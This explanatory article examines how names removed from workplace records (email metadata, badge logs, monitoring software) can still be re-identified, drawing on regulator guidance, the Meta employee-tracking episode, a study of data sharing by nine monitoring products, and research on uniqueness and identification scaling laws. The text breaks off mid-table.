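# What AI can infer about employees from anonymized workplace data

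## Workplace data, anonymity and the three kinds of inference

Office work leaves records. Mail servers log who wrote to whom and when, calendars list meetings, door readers record badge scans, and monitoring software tracks which programs a person has open and for how long. Employers analyze these records to plan office space, look for overloaded teams, investigate security breaches or judge performance. They often first remove names or replace them with codes so that analysts can study the workforce without studying particular people. This protects employees less than it may seem to, because statistical models and, more recently, large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to read and produce language) can sometimes infer from such records who a person is, who they are close to, and what they know or intend.

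Joan Birtles is an invented employee who works in payroll at a company of 1,000 people. Her employer has compiled a week of records in which a code replaces each employee's name. Joan's code is E-4471.

| Record | What the week shows for E-4471 |
|---|---|
| Email metadata | 210 messages, 60 of them to or from E-1093 |
| Calendar | Half an hour with E-1093 on Monday; a private meeting with someone in HR on Friday; four new one-hour meetings next month with E-0912 |
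| Badge swipes | Leeds, third floor; in before 8:00 every day, out at 15:00 on Tuesday; through the front door within seconds of E-0358 at 12:30 on three days |
| App logs | Payroll program, about five hours a day; HR portal, 50 minutes on Thursday, mostly in the parental leave section |

Suppose a colleague from the same floor finds the file. He knows that four people in Leeds use the payroll program, and that only Joan starts before eight and leaves early on Tuesdays to fetch her son, so he identifies her as E-4471. E-1093 shares a half-hour slot every Monday with the other three payroll codes, so it probably belongs to the payroll manager. Shared exits at lunchtime suggest that Joan is friends with E-0358, in another department, which he had not known. He then sees the leave pages, the meeting with HR and the four sessions with E-0912, the most junior person on the team, and concludes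 that Joan is expecting a child and training her stand-in.

He may be wrong about that last part, and he couldn't tell from the file. Payroll staff read leave policies because they calculate leave pay, and the Friday meeting may concern somebody else's leave.

### What the terms mean

Workplace behavioral data are work systems' records of what employees do: messages, meetings, badge and Wi-Fi logs, app use, keystrokes, mouse movement, screenshots and documents. Metadata are the part that shows who communicated with whom, when, how and for how long, without the content. Real products blur this distinction. According to Microsoft's *Data-protection considerations summary*, its workplace analytics software, Viva Insights, uses header information from email and calendar items, which an employer can supplement with HR data such as job title and location. Microsoft's *Personal insights FAQ*, which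 covers the figures employees see about themselves, counts subject lines as metadata, along with start and end times. With a subject line reading "Handover before my leave", Joan's colleague would have had much less to guess.

Joan's file is pseudonymized, meaning that a code replaces her name and anyone with the right additional information, usually a key that matches codes to names, can link the code back to her. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, states in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that a company that keeps information allowing identification, such as the original records, has pseudonymized its data, not anonymized them. Organizations use codes to match separate observations of one person over time, but NIST, the US government's standards institute, warned in its September 2023 guidance on de-identifying government data that the codes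 frequently make it easier to identify people by other means. If E-4471 had not appeared in all four logs, the colleague would have had no reason to connect an early departure on Tuesday with a visit to the HR portal on Thursday.

Anonymized data are data said to be no longer linkable to a person, but somebody has to show this in each case. NIST avoids the word for this reason, and gives the example of a medical file that lists patients' names and identification numbers, the rooms where staff saw them, the times, and their test results. Even after the names and numbers are deleted, anyone who finds a second file of rooms, times and names can join the two and match every result to a name. The publisher of the first file cannot know whether a second one exists. The risk is greater inside a company than among outside readers of a hospital's file, because a company with a room-booking system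 already has a second file of this kind.

Auxiliary information and quasi-identifiers make such a join possible. Auxiliary information is what the person attempting an inference already knows about the target from elsewhere, such as the booking list or the fact that Joan has a son to fetch on Tuesdays. A quasi-identifier is a detail that does not name anyone but narrows the candidates, such as an office, a role or a start date. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board of EU data protection authorities put out for consultation in July, illustrates the idea with a camera over a street. Many people in view are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. The group of people who look the same to an observer is called an anonymity set. In Joan's case, the details were Leeds, payroll and an early start, and together they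 reduced the set to one person.

### Identity, ties and private knowledge

The colleague made three kinds of inference from the file. He worked out whose record it was, an inference about identity that is called re-identification when the record has no name. He worked out who was connected to whom, as manager, workmate or friend, which is an inference about ties. He also formed a view of what Joan was planning, which is an inference about private knowledge, meaning what a person knows, thinks or plans. Inferences about private knowledge are a type of attribute inference, which is the deduction of any fact about a person that the data do not state.

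*A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) uses a similar division, separating disclosure of a user's identity, relationships and sensitive attributes such as date of birth or home address. A guess about someone's intention is harder to check than a guess about their date of birth. No register records intentions, they may change within the week, and the person may not have decided yet, so it is often unclear what would count as a correct guess.

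Removing names helps only against the first of these inferences. Joan's employer has the original mail logs, which include names, so anyone who can read them can look for her friendships and plans without re-identifying any records. *Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (2014), a guide for researchers who gather behavioral data, likewise says that protecting network data against re-identification is only part of the solution, because a person's position among her contacts can disclose things she would like to keep private.

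An observer can sometimes learn what people think without linking any answer to a person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company asks each team to rate its culture from 1 to 5 and tells the line manager only how many people chose each score. If everyone on the team took part and nobody gave a score above 3, the manager knows that every member of the team holds a critical view.

The kinds of inference also help one another. The Monday meetings that revealed a reporting line would have helped the colleague identify the manager's code even if he had known nothing else about E-1093. Once he had matched a few codes to names, there would have been fewer candidates for the remaining codes.

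It can be hard to tell where inference from a person's data stops and ordinary generalization begins. If a survey shows that green is a popular color, one may guess that Connor likes green, but the survey did not expose him. For less obvious cases, the EDPB offers a test, which is to run the same anonymizing process on the original records and on a copy with everything about one person removed, then try to make the inference from each result. An inference that works equally well without the person's records rests on knowledge of people in general, while one that works only with them rests on those records. For example, one could still infer roughly what payroll staff in Leeds earn after removing Joan's data, but not that she spent Thursday afternoon reading about parental leave.

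The test shows whether a dataset exposes the people in it, but not whether an inference is harmless to the person it is applied to. For example, a company could learn from the records of former staff that people who decline meetings more than a month ahead tend to resign. It could then suspect a new recruit who does the same of planning to resign, even though the recruit's data played no part in finding the pattern and the old dataset may remain anonymous.

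### Who is looking, and what they already hold

Whether these inferences succeed depends a good deal on who is making them. The employer is the best placed, since it has the key, the HR files and usually the original logs. But people within a large company have different levels of access. An analyst may have the coded file while only two administrators can open the key, so the codes make it somewhat harder for the analyst to identify employees.

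A manager with a dashboard sees limited data but knows the people it describes. Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* describes a minimum group size of at least five for the insights that leaders and managers see in Outlook and Teams, and a filter that hides subject lines and meeting titles containing words the company has listed as sensitive. But the manager of a team of six knows who was on holiday, who missed a promotion and who has been arguing with whom. Similarly, the EDPB notes that colleagues will often have limited access to the data but may have the additional information needed to identify someone. The ICO gives the example of an employee who realizes that an absence statistic must refer to a colleague on long-term sick leave.

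A software vendor, by contrast, may have very large amounts of data but little idea who Joan Birtles is. Vendors also restrict their own staff's access. Microsoft states that its personnel have no standing access to customer data, including the insights about individual users, and receive access only when a task such as troubleshooting requires it. Such a rule makes it less likely that anyone will look at the data, but it doesn't limit what someone who did look could infer.

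An outsider with leaked data starts with the file and public sources such as professional profiles, press releases and conference programs. Britain's ICO calls this person a "motivated intruder", someone reasonably competent who has access to the internet and public documents and is willing to question people who know the target. The ICO's list of likely sources now includes generative AI chatbots. What the outsider can infer also depends heavily on what else leaked. In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares a file in which people can be identified only by using the company's internal records. Its network security is out of date, so a thief who intercepted the file could probably steal those records too.

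The newest observer is the AI assistant with access to company files. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes workplace agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out tasks, as having direct access to company data stores ranging from emails to meeting transcripts. In its risk model, a user asks the agent to write to somebody. The agent searches the user's data, retrieves some entries the task requires and others the recipient should not see, and has to keep them apart. Microsoft says in its guidance for administrators that its Copilot assistant can reach mailboxes and documents across an organization's Microsoft 365 data, but surfaces only what the individual user has permission to view. The assistant should therefore give users no access they didn't already have. But few people would read through 4,000 documents to find the three that mention a colleague's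 leave, and an assistant can search them in moments. Old, overly generous permissions therefore matter more, and Microsoft lists access to information beyond what users need for their role among the risks of an unsecured deployment.

These observers can also combine what they know. A thief who has the file but knows nothing about the office could identify people in it with the help of one talkative employee. The EDPB therefore asks how likely it is that a whole "chain" of means comes together, even when no single party could identify anyone alone.

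The same file can therefore be anonymous to one reader but not to another. The EDPB gives an example in which a company publishes the total it pays its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that five of them make up the whole of a product team costing €480,000. A reader of the published figure learns nobody's salary, but a reader who also has the internal report can subtract one number from the other and find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. The difference is the second reader's auxiliary information, and what readers have can change after publication, through a leak or a second report. Data is therefore anonymous only to a given observer, based on what that observer can get hold of now. Colleagues are the hardest observers to allow for because most of what they know is unrecorded, and the ICO notes that it is easier to establish that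 a recorded fact is available than that somebody knows something.

### Precision, recall and the chance baseline

Inferences are rarely certain, but they can still matter. NIST counts it as a disclosure when a data release makes an intruder 90% sure, up from 50%, that a given person is in a dataset, even if the person is not in it. Evaluating inferences therefore requires a way to measure how good a set of guesses is.

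Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people at Joan's company plan to resign within six months, and that a model flags 40 employees as likely to leave, 20 of whom do plan to. The model's precision, the share of its guesses that are right, is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Its recall, the share of all true cases that it finds, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The chance baseline is what random guessing would achieve. Forty employees picked at random would include an average of two who plan to resign, a precision of 5%. The model's precision is therefore ten times the chance baseline, but half the employees it flags are wrongly suspected of planning to leave.

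Accuracy, the share of all employees the model classifies correctly, would hide most of this. The model makes 50 mistakes (20 false alarms and 30 missed leavers), so its accuracy is 95%, the same as that of a model that flagged nobody.

The baseline depends on the kind of inference. For identification, it depends on the gallery, the set of candidates the observer is searching. A random guess is right one time in four within Joan's payroll group and one time in 1,000 across the company, so a 30% success rate would be unremarkable in the group but alarming across the company. For ties, the baseline depends on the number of pairs of people. A company of 1,000 contains 499,500 possible pairs, and if each employee has ten close working ties, about 5,000 of those pairs, or 1%, are real ties. A model that labeled every pair unconnected would therefore be 99% accurate without finding any ties.

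Precision and recall usually pull against each other. An observer who acts only on the most confident guesses will tend to be right more often but miss more people. This suits someone who wants to embarrass any employee, but is little use for finding out about a particular one. It also requires a usable measure of confidence. In a hypothetical example from the EDPB, someone tries to infer every salary in a large organization, gets one right, and can only guess which one it is. The EDPB does not consider this an effective technique.

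A careless employer may still act on such guesses. An employee wrongly predicted to resign can lose a promotion as easily as one who really is about to leave. The ICO treats an income inferred from the price of someone's house as personal data about the homeowner, even when the figure is wrong.

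## What employers collect and who receives it

What an observer could learn about Joan Birtles depends first on which records her employer keeps, which in turn depends on why it wants them. Employers monitor staff to measure productivity, protect intellectual property, enforce workplace policies and meet legal obligations, according to *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of the legal limits and harms of monitoring. The purpose also largely determines whether names stay on the records. A company planning its office space can count occupied desks without knowing who sat at them, but it needs records that identify employees to dock someone's pay or trace a leaked document.

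### Activity monitors

An activity monitor is a program that records how an employee uses a work computer or phone. Critics call such programs "bossware". Their predecessor was the mechanical time clock, which the brothers Willard and Harlow Bundy invented in the 1880s, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*. An activity monitor can make thousands of entries a day for each worker, compared with a couple on a time clock.

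The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, has sorted these programs by what they track. *Good Intentions, Bad Inventions* (2022), a study of how employees judge workplace technologies, lists the group's five categories: time at the computer, including idle time; keystrokes; websites, apps, social media and email; screenshots; and webcam footage of faces, posture or eye movements. These records vary widely in detail. Idle time may be recorded as one number an hour, while a keystroke log can hold the whole text of a message, including sentences the writer deleted before sending it. A screenshot can also capture messages the employee received from colleagues or customers.

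Most of these records keep employees' names because managers use them to pay and appraise people. In 2020 a worker told the US broadcaster NPR about Time Doctor, software that downloaded videos of employees' screens and could take a webcam picture every ten minutes (Michigan Public, 2020). If she was idle for a few minutes, a pop-up gave her 60 seconds to start working again before the software paused her paid time.

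Software can receive employee data and act on it before any manager does. *When Bossware Manages Workers* (2025), a report from the US workers' rights organization NELP, uses "bossware" for everything from the programs that collect data to the automated systems that help employers schedule shifts, allocate tasks, set wages, evaluate performance and impose discipline.

Security software runs on many of the same computers and records some of the same data for the security team. One type, user and entity behavior analytics, learns each account's normal activity and raises an alert when something unusual happens, such as thousands of files being downloaded at night. It has to follow each account over time, so it needs at least a stable code for every employee, and an investigator who receives an alert will want the employee's name. *My Privacy for their Security* (2022), a study of employees'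 views of such software, considers employers' reasons for collecting this data better justified than their reasons for productivity monitoring. That seems right, but a log of the files an employee opened could also be used to assess the employee's performance, and only the employer's own rules prevent that.

### Analytics built into office software

Many employers' office software already logs email, meetings, chats and calls, so they need no separate monitoring tool. Workplace analytics products turn these logs into statistics, and Microsoft's Viva Insights is the main example. It works largely from metadata and can calculate how many hours people spend in meetings, how much they work in the evening and how much uninterrupted time they have on their calendars.

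Employees see figures about themselves, and managers see figures for groups of at least the minimum size. Company analysts can work with finer data, including tables that have one row per employee and a code in place of the name. Joan's row might show that she works in payroll in Leeds, spent 11 hours in meetings this week and wrote email for two hours after 6 p.m. Her department and office let the company compare groups, such as how busy payroll and sales are, but they are also quasi-identifiers, details that help a reader work out which row is hers.

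Microsoft faced a dispute over whether to report on groups or individuals with an earlier product, Productivity Score. This Office 365 feature analyzed how much time a user spent in programs such as Outlook and Teams. According to *Trends in Workplace Wearable Technologies and Connected-Worker Solutions* (2022), privacy advocates objected that it looked like a tool for watching individual workers remotely.

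Administrators can often retrieve the original records, including names, regardless of what an analytics product displays. Slack's enterprise customers can export every message, reaction and file transfer, including those in private channels and direct messages where company policy allows it. Google Workspace administrators can see email metadata and where people log in from. These examples come from *Your Boss Is Watching*, an article on the consumer technology site Gadget Review, and the exact access depends on the license and settings.

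### Screening of messages

Communications screening goes further than analytics because it examines the content of messages. Software searches email and chat for signs of misconduct and passes suspicious items to a reviewer, usually in compliance, legal or HR. Its makers often justify it by citing insider trading, sexual harassment and other inappropriate behavior, according to *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies on the social effects of data use. One product the collection describes, Wiretap, monitored workplace chat for threats, intimidation and other harassment.

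A second product, Digital Reasoning, looked for subtler signs, such as "context switching", in which an employee leaves a workplace app like Slack for an encrypted one like Signal. The software infers intention from a change in behavior, without having read any message that shows wrongdoing. Two colleagues might move to Signal to plan a leak or a surprise party. The alert doesn't show which, so a reviewer has to ask or guess.

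Permanently removing names from such a system would defeat its purpose. An employer could hide them from the first reviewer and reveal them only once a message looks serious, but that reviewer would often be able to tell from the message who wrote it.

Screening also collects information about people who have no agreement with the employer. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026), an Associated Press report on workplace monitoring, mentions college administrators who read an adjunct professor's comments to students on their personal essays. The college was monitoring the professor, but such comments are likely to disclose something about the students too.

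### Badges, Wi-Fi and phones

A door reader records a card number, a door and a time. The access system checks whose card it is before opening the door, so the original log is tied to a name, which the security team can usually look up. A Wi-Fi network records which device connected to which access point and when. Each access point covers only part of a building, so the log shows roughly where the device went, perhaps to within a few rooms. If employees sign in with their work accounts, that path is also tied to a name.

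Staff who plan office space could do their work with hourly counts of people on each floor. They may instead receive coded individual records, like the ones in Joan's file, so that they can answer questions they couldn't answer from counts, such as whether the same people come in every Tuesday.

Warehouses have used or tested closer tracking than most offices. *Trends in Workplace Wearable Technologies and Connected-Worker Solutions* describes a wristband that Amazon was developing, which would use ultrasonic devices to locate each worker in real time and vibrate to direct the wearer to the next task. Employers that require staff to clock in through a phone app may be able to track their phones to their homes, depending on how the app works. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* points out that employers can also monitor personal phones, tablets and computers that employees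 connect to company systems.

### Recording work to train AI

Employers use the systems described so far to learn about their staff or offices. A newer reason for recording work is to train an AI model to do it. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes reports that in January 2026 OpenAI was asking outside contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, after removing confidential material. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, decided to record its own employees as they worked.

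Meta told US staff in April 2026 that it was installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on their computers. The tool would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to internal memos described in the Reuters report *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Meta wanted to build AI agents that could carry out office tasks by themselves, but its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. He added that safeguards protected "sensitive content" but did not explain what kinds of data they would exclude.

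Meta employees asked how the tool would avoid capturing their health and financial information, especially since it could observe them in Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, replied that Gmail was an approved context and that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer. He also said that the project had completed a privacy review and that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. Casey Newton's newsletter, Platformer, published these exchanges in *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

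MCI collected more than the first announcement suggested. Reuters reported in June that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites and captured emails and chats that colleagues outside the United States sent to US staff, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, said that the company had installed the tool only on US employees' devices and that its focus was on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens, though a recording made for that purpose can still contain that content.

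One employee analyzed MCI's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and others replicated her analysis. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, the web addresses people visited, anything they copied and pasted, and the times when their computers slept and woke. She also found that MCI stored this data unencrypted. Arnold called her post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address specific claims, so it is unclear which are correct. If her analysis was right, MCI is an example of an employer reusing security records for another purpose.

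Meta told employees in a question-and-answer document that MCI data would be "dissociated" from identifying employee information, so nobody could look up or delete a particular person's data, Allwork.Space reported. This does not show that the data were anonymized. Deleting the employee number from a screen snapshot leaves the name at the top of the inbox visible unless a further step removes it, and a keystroke log can likewise contain the name someone typed to sign an email. A company may be unable to gather all of one employee's records on request even though anyone who opens a single record can see whose it is.

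In May more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program, warning among other things that collecting the data risked breaches. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the number later passed 1,800, and that staff worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and about training systems that might replace them. Meta had announced plans to lay off a tenth of its workforce in the same period.

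At the start of June, Meta partly rolled back its employee tracking. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reports, based on an internal memo, that employees could now pause the tracker for 30 minutes at a time and that some could request an exemption. An employee who paused the tracker first could book a medical appointment without recording it. A message from a colleague abroad could still be recorded if it arrived after the 30 minutes ended.

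Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open data collected through MCI. According to a Meta vice president's account reported by SQ Magazine, the company first identified the problem on June 18 and responded within four hours, but the fix was incomplete. An internal security notice on June 22 said that 45,000 tables were exposed in Hive, a system for storing and searching very large datasets. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported from company documents that the tables included "private conversations, people and performance data" and full transcriptions. HR Brew's *Meta's employee tracking AI tool put on hold*, citing Quartz, says they also included one employee's tax and medical records. Meta suspended the program indefinitely on June 22.

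Bosworth had earlier assured staff that the program was "tightly controlled". He later told them that the company had misconfigured its access control lists, the settings that determine who can open a file. In an interview filmed in late June and reported in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he said that a researcher working with the data had put a transformed version of it in the wrong place inside the company. He said he didn't suspect foul play and that there had been no breach from outside. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

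The incident was therefore an exposure, and nobody reported a re-identification attack. A curious colleague would probably not have needed one, since private conversations and performance records tend to contain names. By Bosworth's account, only a handful of people had been able to see the data, but that limit depended on access settings. The exposure opened the data to a workforce of tens of thousands, including the teammates who would most easily recognize one another's work.

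In mid-September, Business Standard reported that Meta considered the program suspended, not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it resumed. As of early December 2026, no later announcement appears to have changed this. Meta has not explained how it used the data it had collected, or whether it trained a model on them.

### What monitoring products send to other companies

As far as anyone has reported, the Meta data stayed inside Meta, but data from commercial monitoring products often leave the employer. *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined nine such products: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, Vericlock and When I Work.

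The researchers posed as customers. They created both boss and employee accounts on each product's desktop and mobile versions, and used HTTP Toolkit, an open-source program that intercepts internet traffic, to see what each product sent and where (Northeastern Global News, *Workers’ information shared with third-party companies, new research reveals*, 2026). The great advantage of this method is that it doesn't rely on what companies disclose. Only two of the nine vendors named specific outside recipients in their privacy policies or terms, and the tests found recipients that even those two had left out.

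All nine products sent identifying details to other companies, including first and last names, email addresses and employers' names. The team recorded 121 distinct instances, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. Of these, 76 involved managers' accounts and 45 involved other workers' accounts, so the people who buy the software have their details shared too. There were 104 instances in web browsers and 39 in mobile apps, with some appearing in both. These figures come from the study's website, *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026).

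The products also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses, device details, pages visited and unique identifiers, to 145 outside domains. Each product contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Three of the nine products had features that could track a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background, and three could require access to a phone's motion sensors before the worker clocked in.

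Activity records reveal more about an employee when they can be linked to her name. Suppose Joan's employer used one of these products, and an analytics company received her email address when she logged in and a unique identifier each time she opened a page. If both came from the same session, the company could attach her name to the identifier and to any later data that carried it. It would know when she was at work and roughly where, without seeing her employer's files. The researchers note that data brokers sell "data append" services, which match an email address to a person's name, home address and phone number. An outside company that didn't know who Joan was could buy the information it needed to identify her.

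Each instance is one recorded case of sharing, so the count doesn't measure how many companies or workers were involved or how much data was shared. Several domains can belong to one company, as google.com and googletagmanager.com do. Northeastern University announced that the products share data with "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies, but 145 domains are too few to support that claim. The domains also serve very different purposes. For example, stripe.com belongs to a payment processor, which a vendor that takes card payments has an ordinary reason to contact.

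The study measured what data the products sent, not what the recipients did with it. Its tests show that Facebook can receive the information that a named person works for a named company and uses a particular monitoring product. The published findings don't list screenshots or keystroke logs among the items sent, so they don't show that Facebook receives a recording of anyone's working day.

Four of the nine vendors replied to the researchers. Deputy's chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, wrote that the company uses trusted vendors, as is standard in the industry, and shares only the minimum necessary information, "the vast majority of which is non-identifiable". His statement is compatible with the findings, because data that is mostly non-identifiable can still identify a worker if it includes an email address.

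### How common monitoring is

About 78% of US employers use online monitoring tools, according to a 2025 ExpressVPN survey cited by Northeastern Global News. ExpressVPN sells virtual private networks, which hide internet traffic from observers, so it benefits when people worry about being watched. That is a reason to ask how it arrived at the figure, though the figure could still be accurate. Polls of this kind can produce very different numbers for several reasons.

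Polls may define monitoring differently. A company that blocks gambling sites and logs attempts to visit them could truthfully say it uses an online monitoring tool, and so could one that photographs its staff every ten minutes. Polls may also survey different people. A manager may know about software that employees have never noticed, while an employee who has read about bossware may suspect monitoring that isn't there. A poll of people who volunteer for online surveys will also reach a different population from a statistics office's random sample of workers.

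The share of employers that use monitoring tools can also be very different from the share of employees who work for such employers. Suppose 78 of 100 companies use these tools. If those 78 have 20 employees each and the other 22 have 1,000 each, under 7% of all employees work for a company that monitors. If the sizes are reversed, more than 99% do. A company that monitors may also track only some of its employees, such as call center staff but not accountants.

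News reports give rough counts rather than a percentage. The Associated Press reported in August 2026 that thousands of employers track workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications, while The Verge put the number of workplaces that use monitoring software in the hundreds of thousands. Either count shows that the practice is well established. An employee can't use any of these figures to estimate how likely it is that her own keystrokes are on file, and the ExpressVPN figure doesn't measure the share of workers whom employers watch closely.

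### What workers object to

*My Privacy for their Security* reports that about half of employees in earlier surveys opposed productivity monitoring because they were unsure whether their personal information would stay private. Their doubt was reasonable, given the Meta exposure and the tests of the nine products.

Others object to what the measurements leave out. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whom the Associated Press interviewed, saw patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, and often needed an interpreter to talk to them. Her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long. Even if the records were accurate, they would have supported a false conclusion about her work if a reader ignored the interpreter.

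Many workers also take monitoring as a sign of distrust. The woman who described Time Doctor in 2020 said that she felt ashamed after stepping away briefly to speak to a colleague by phone, and that her co-workers were upset but too afraid to complain. Security and compliance staff need records to investigate a data theft or a harassment complaint. That need justifies keeping certain records for certain investigations, but it is a poor argument for a pop-up that times bathroom visits.

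Wilneida Negrón, research director at Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, told the Associated Press that many employers are open about their tools and involve employee boards in reviewing them, while others track and score people without telling them. She said that employers can now assemble "dossiers" from many sources and use them to punish workers or try to predict what they will do. She added that employers tend to test the more intrusive methods first on the workers with the least bargaining power.

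## Why small groups and detailed records make people identifiable

Joan Birtles's colleague needed only three details to find her record. In a bigger office, he might have needed four or five. The number of people a file exposes in this way depends on how many people are in it and how much detail it gives about each one. Anyone who has a simple table can work out that number by counting.

### Counting combinations

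Suppose an observer knows certain details about everyone in a file, such as department and start year, and tries to pick out each person's record. If four people share the same details, he can only guess among the four records in that anonymity set and will be right a quarter of the time. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, call the average of these chances "correctness" and write it as

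κ = (1/n) Σ 1/|S(x)|

Here n is the number of people in the file, |S(x)| is the size of person x's anonymity set, and the sum runs over all n people.

Each person in a set of four adds 1/4 to the sum, and each person in a set of fifty adds 1/50, so every set adds 1 in total. Therefore, κ is the number of distinct combinations of details divided by the number of people.

In a firm of 200 people split evenly into ten departments, an observer who knows only an employee's department has a 1 in 20 chance of identifying them, which matches the formula's result of 10/200, or 5%. If the observer also knows everyone's office, role and start year, and the four details together produce 120 distinct combinations, the average chance rises to 120/200, or 60%. An extra detail can split an anonymity set but can't merge two, so learning more never lowers κ.

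κ is an average, so it can hide large differences in risk between people. If nine of the ten departments had one member each and the tenth had 191, κ would still be 5%, but the observer would identify nine people with certainty. The formula also assumes that the observer has correct facts about the target and knows that the target is in the file. A colleague who misremembers Joan's start year, for example, will search the wrong group of records.

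### Early results

In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave each voter's name, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Hospital records in circulation at the time left out the name but included the other three details. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, and the city had only 54,805 voters. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census figures to estimate that the three details were likely to make 87% of the US population unique. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the ZIP code analysis with 2000 census data and got 63%.

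Location can narrow the candidates as much as a birth date can. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge measured how many US workers share the same home and work areas. For the median worker, this group, called the anonymity set, contained 34,980 people when both locations were known by county, 21 by census tract, and one by census block. These counts include workers at all employers, so a file of one company's staff that lists home tracts would usually leave fewer than 21 candidates.

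Unlike a census form, a record of behavior can have thousands of possible entries, most of them blank for any one person. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers without their names. Each subscriber had rated a tiny fraction of the catalog, so two people's lists rarely looked alike. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings was enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. They noted that someone might learn this much from a water-cooler chat with a colleague.

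In those tests, the researchers drew the observer's assumed knowledge from the Netflix data itself. They also compared the Netflix data with real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, and found strong matches for two. They kept the sample small to respect IMDb's terms, so the result doesn't reliably show how often such an attempt would succeed.

Phone records gave a similar result for movement. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) analyzed fifteen months of data on 1.5 million people. Each "point" was an hour and the area around one antenna, and four points were enough to single out 95% of the people. The share varies by population, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone* reports that four points singled out about 75% of people in Shenzhen. The number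 of people in the data has much less effect. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports that three points singled out 98% of people among 100,000 and 93% among a million.

To identify someone whose record is unique in a file, an observer still has to find out where that person was at four particular times.

### How success falls as the group grows

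Researchers usually test an identification technique on a few hundred or a few thousand people, but its success rate falls as the dataset includes more people. Rocher and colleagues wanted to predict how fast it falls, and they distinguish three kinds of matching. Exact matching uses a fixed set of details, such as department and start year. Sparse matching uses a few points from a long record, such as four places or eight films. Robust matching uses machine learning to compare information that is approximate or changes over time, such as two photographs of the same face.

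Their model starts from exact matching. Let πᵢ be the probability that a randomly chosen person has combination i. The chance that at least one of n people has it is 1 − (1 − πᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these chances over all combinations gives the expected number of distinct combinations, and dividing by n gives the expected correctness:

κ(n) = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − πᵢ)ⁿ]

This is the same count as in the 200-person firm, but one can make it before seeing the full table. Nobody knows all the probabilities, so Rocher and colleagues model them with a Pitman–Yor process, which ecologists also use when sampling species. As a sample grows, each new employee may repeat an existing combination or add a new one, just as each new animal may belong to a species already on the list or to a new one.

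The shape of the curve depends on entropy and tail complexity. Entropy measures, in bits, how much the details narrow the search on average. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so knowing which of ten equally sized departments someone works in gives about 3.3 bits. Tail complexity measures how much rare combinations of details matter. It is −1 when there is a limited number of equally common combinations, 0 when rare ones thin out quickly, and 1 when there are many rare ones. With many rare combinations, new ones keep appearing as the group grows, so correctness declines slowly. With few, correctness can stay high for a while and then drop steeply.

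Entropy alone doesn't reliably predict how identifiable people are. A popular rule of thumb holds that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because halving the world's population 33 times leaves one person. By that reasoning, ten bits would be enough for a company of 1,000. But ten bits correspond to 1,024 equally common combinations, and if 1,000 people were assigned to these at random, many would share a combination with someone else. The formula gives a correctness of about 64%. Real combinations are also far from equally common. Across 400 datasets, an entropy-only model had almost eleven times the error of the two-number model.

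Rocher and colleagues tested their law on 476 curves that plot correctness against gallery size. The table shows the law's typical error (root-mean-square error) in percentage points.

| Kind of matching | Fitted to the full curve | Forecast from a tenth of the people | Forecast from a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.3 | 5.1 | 12.2 |
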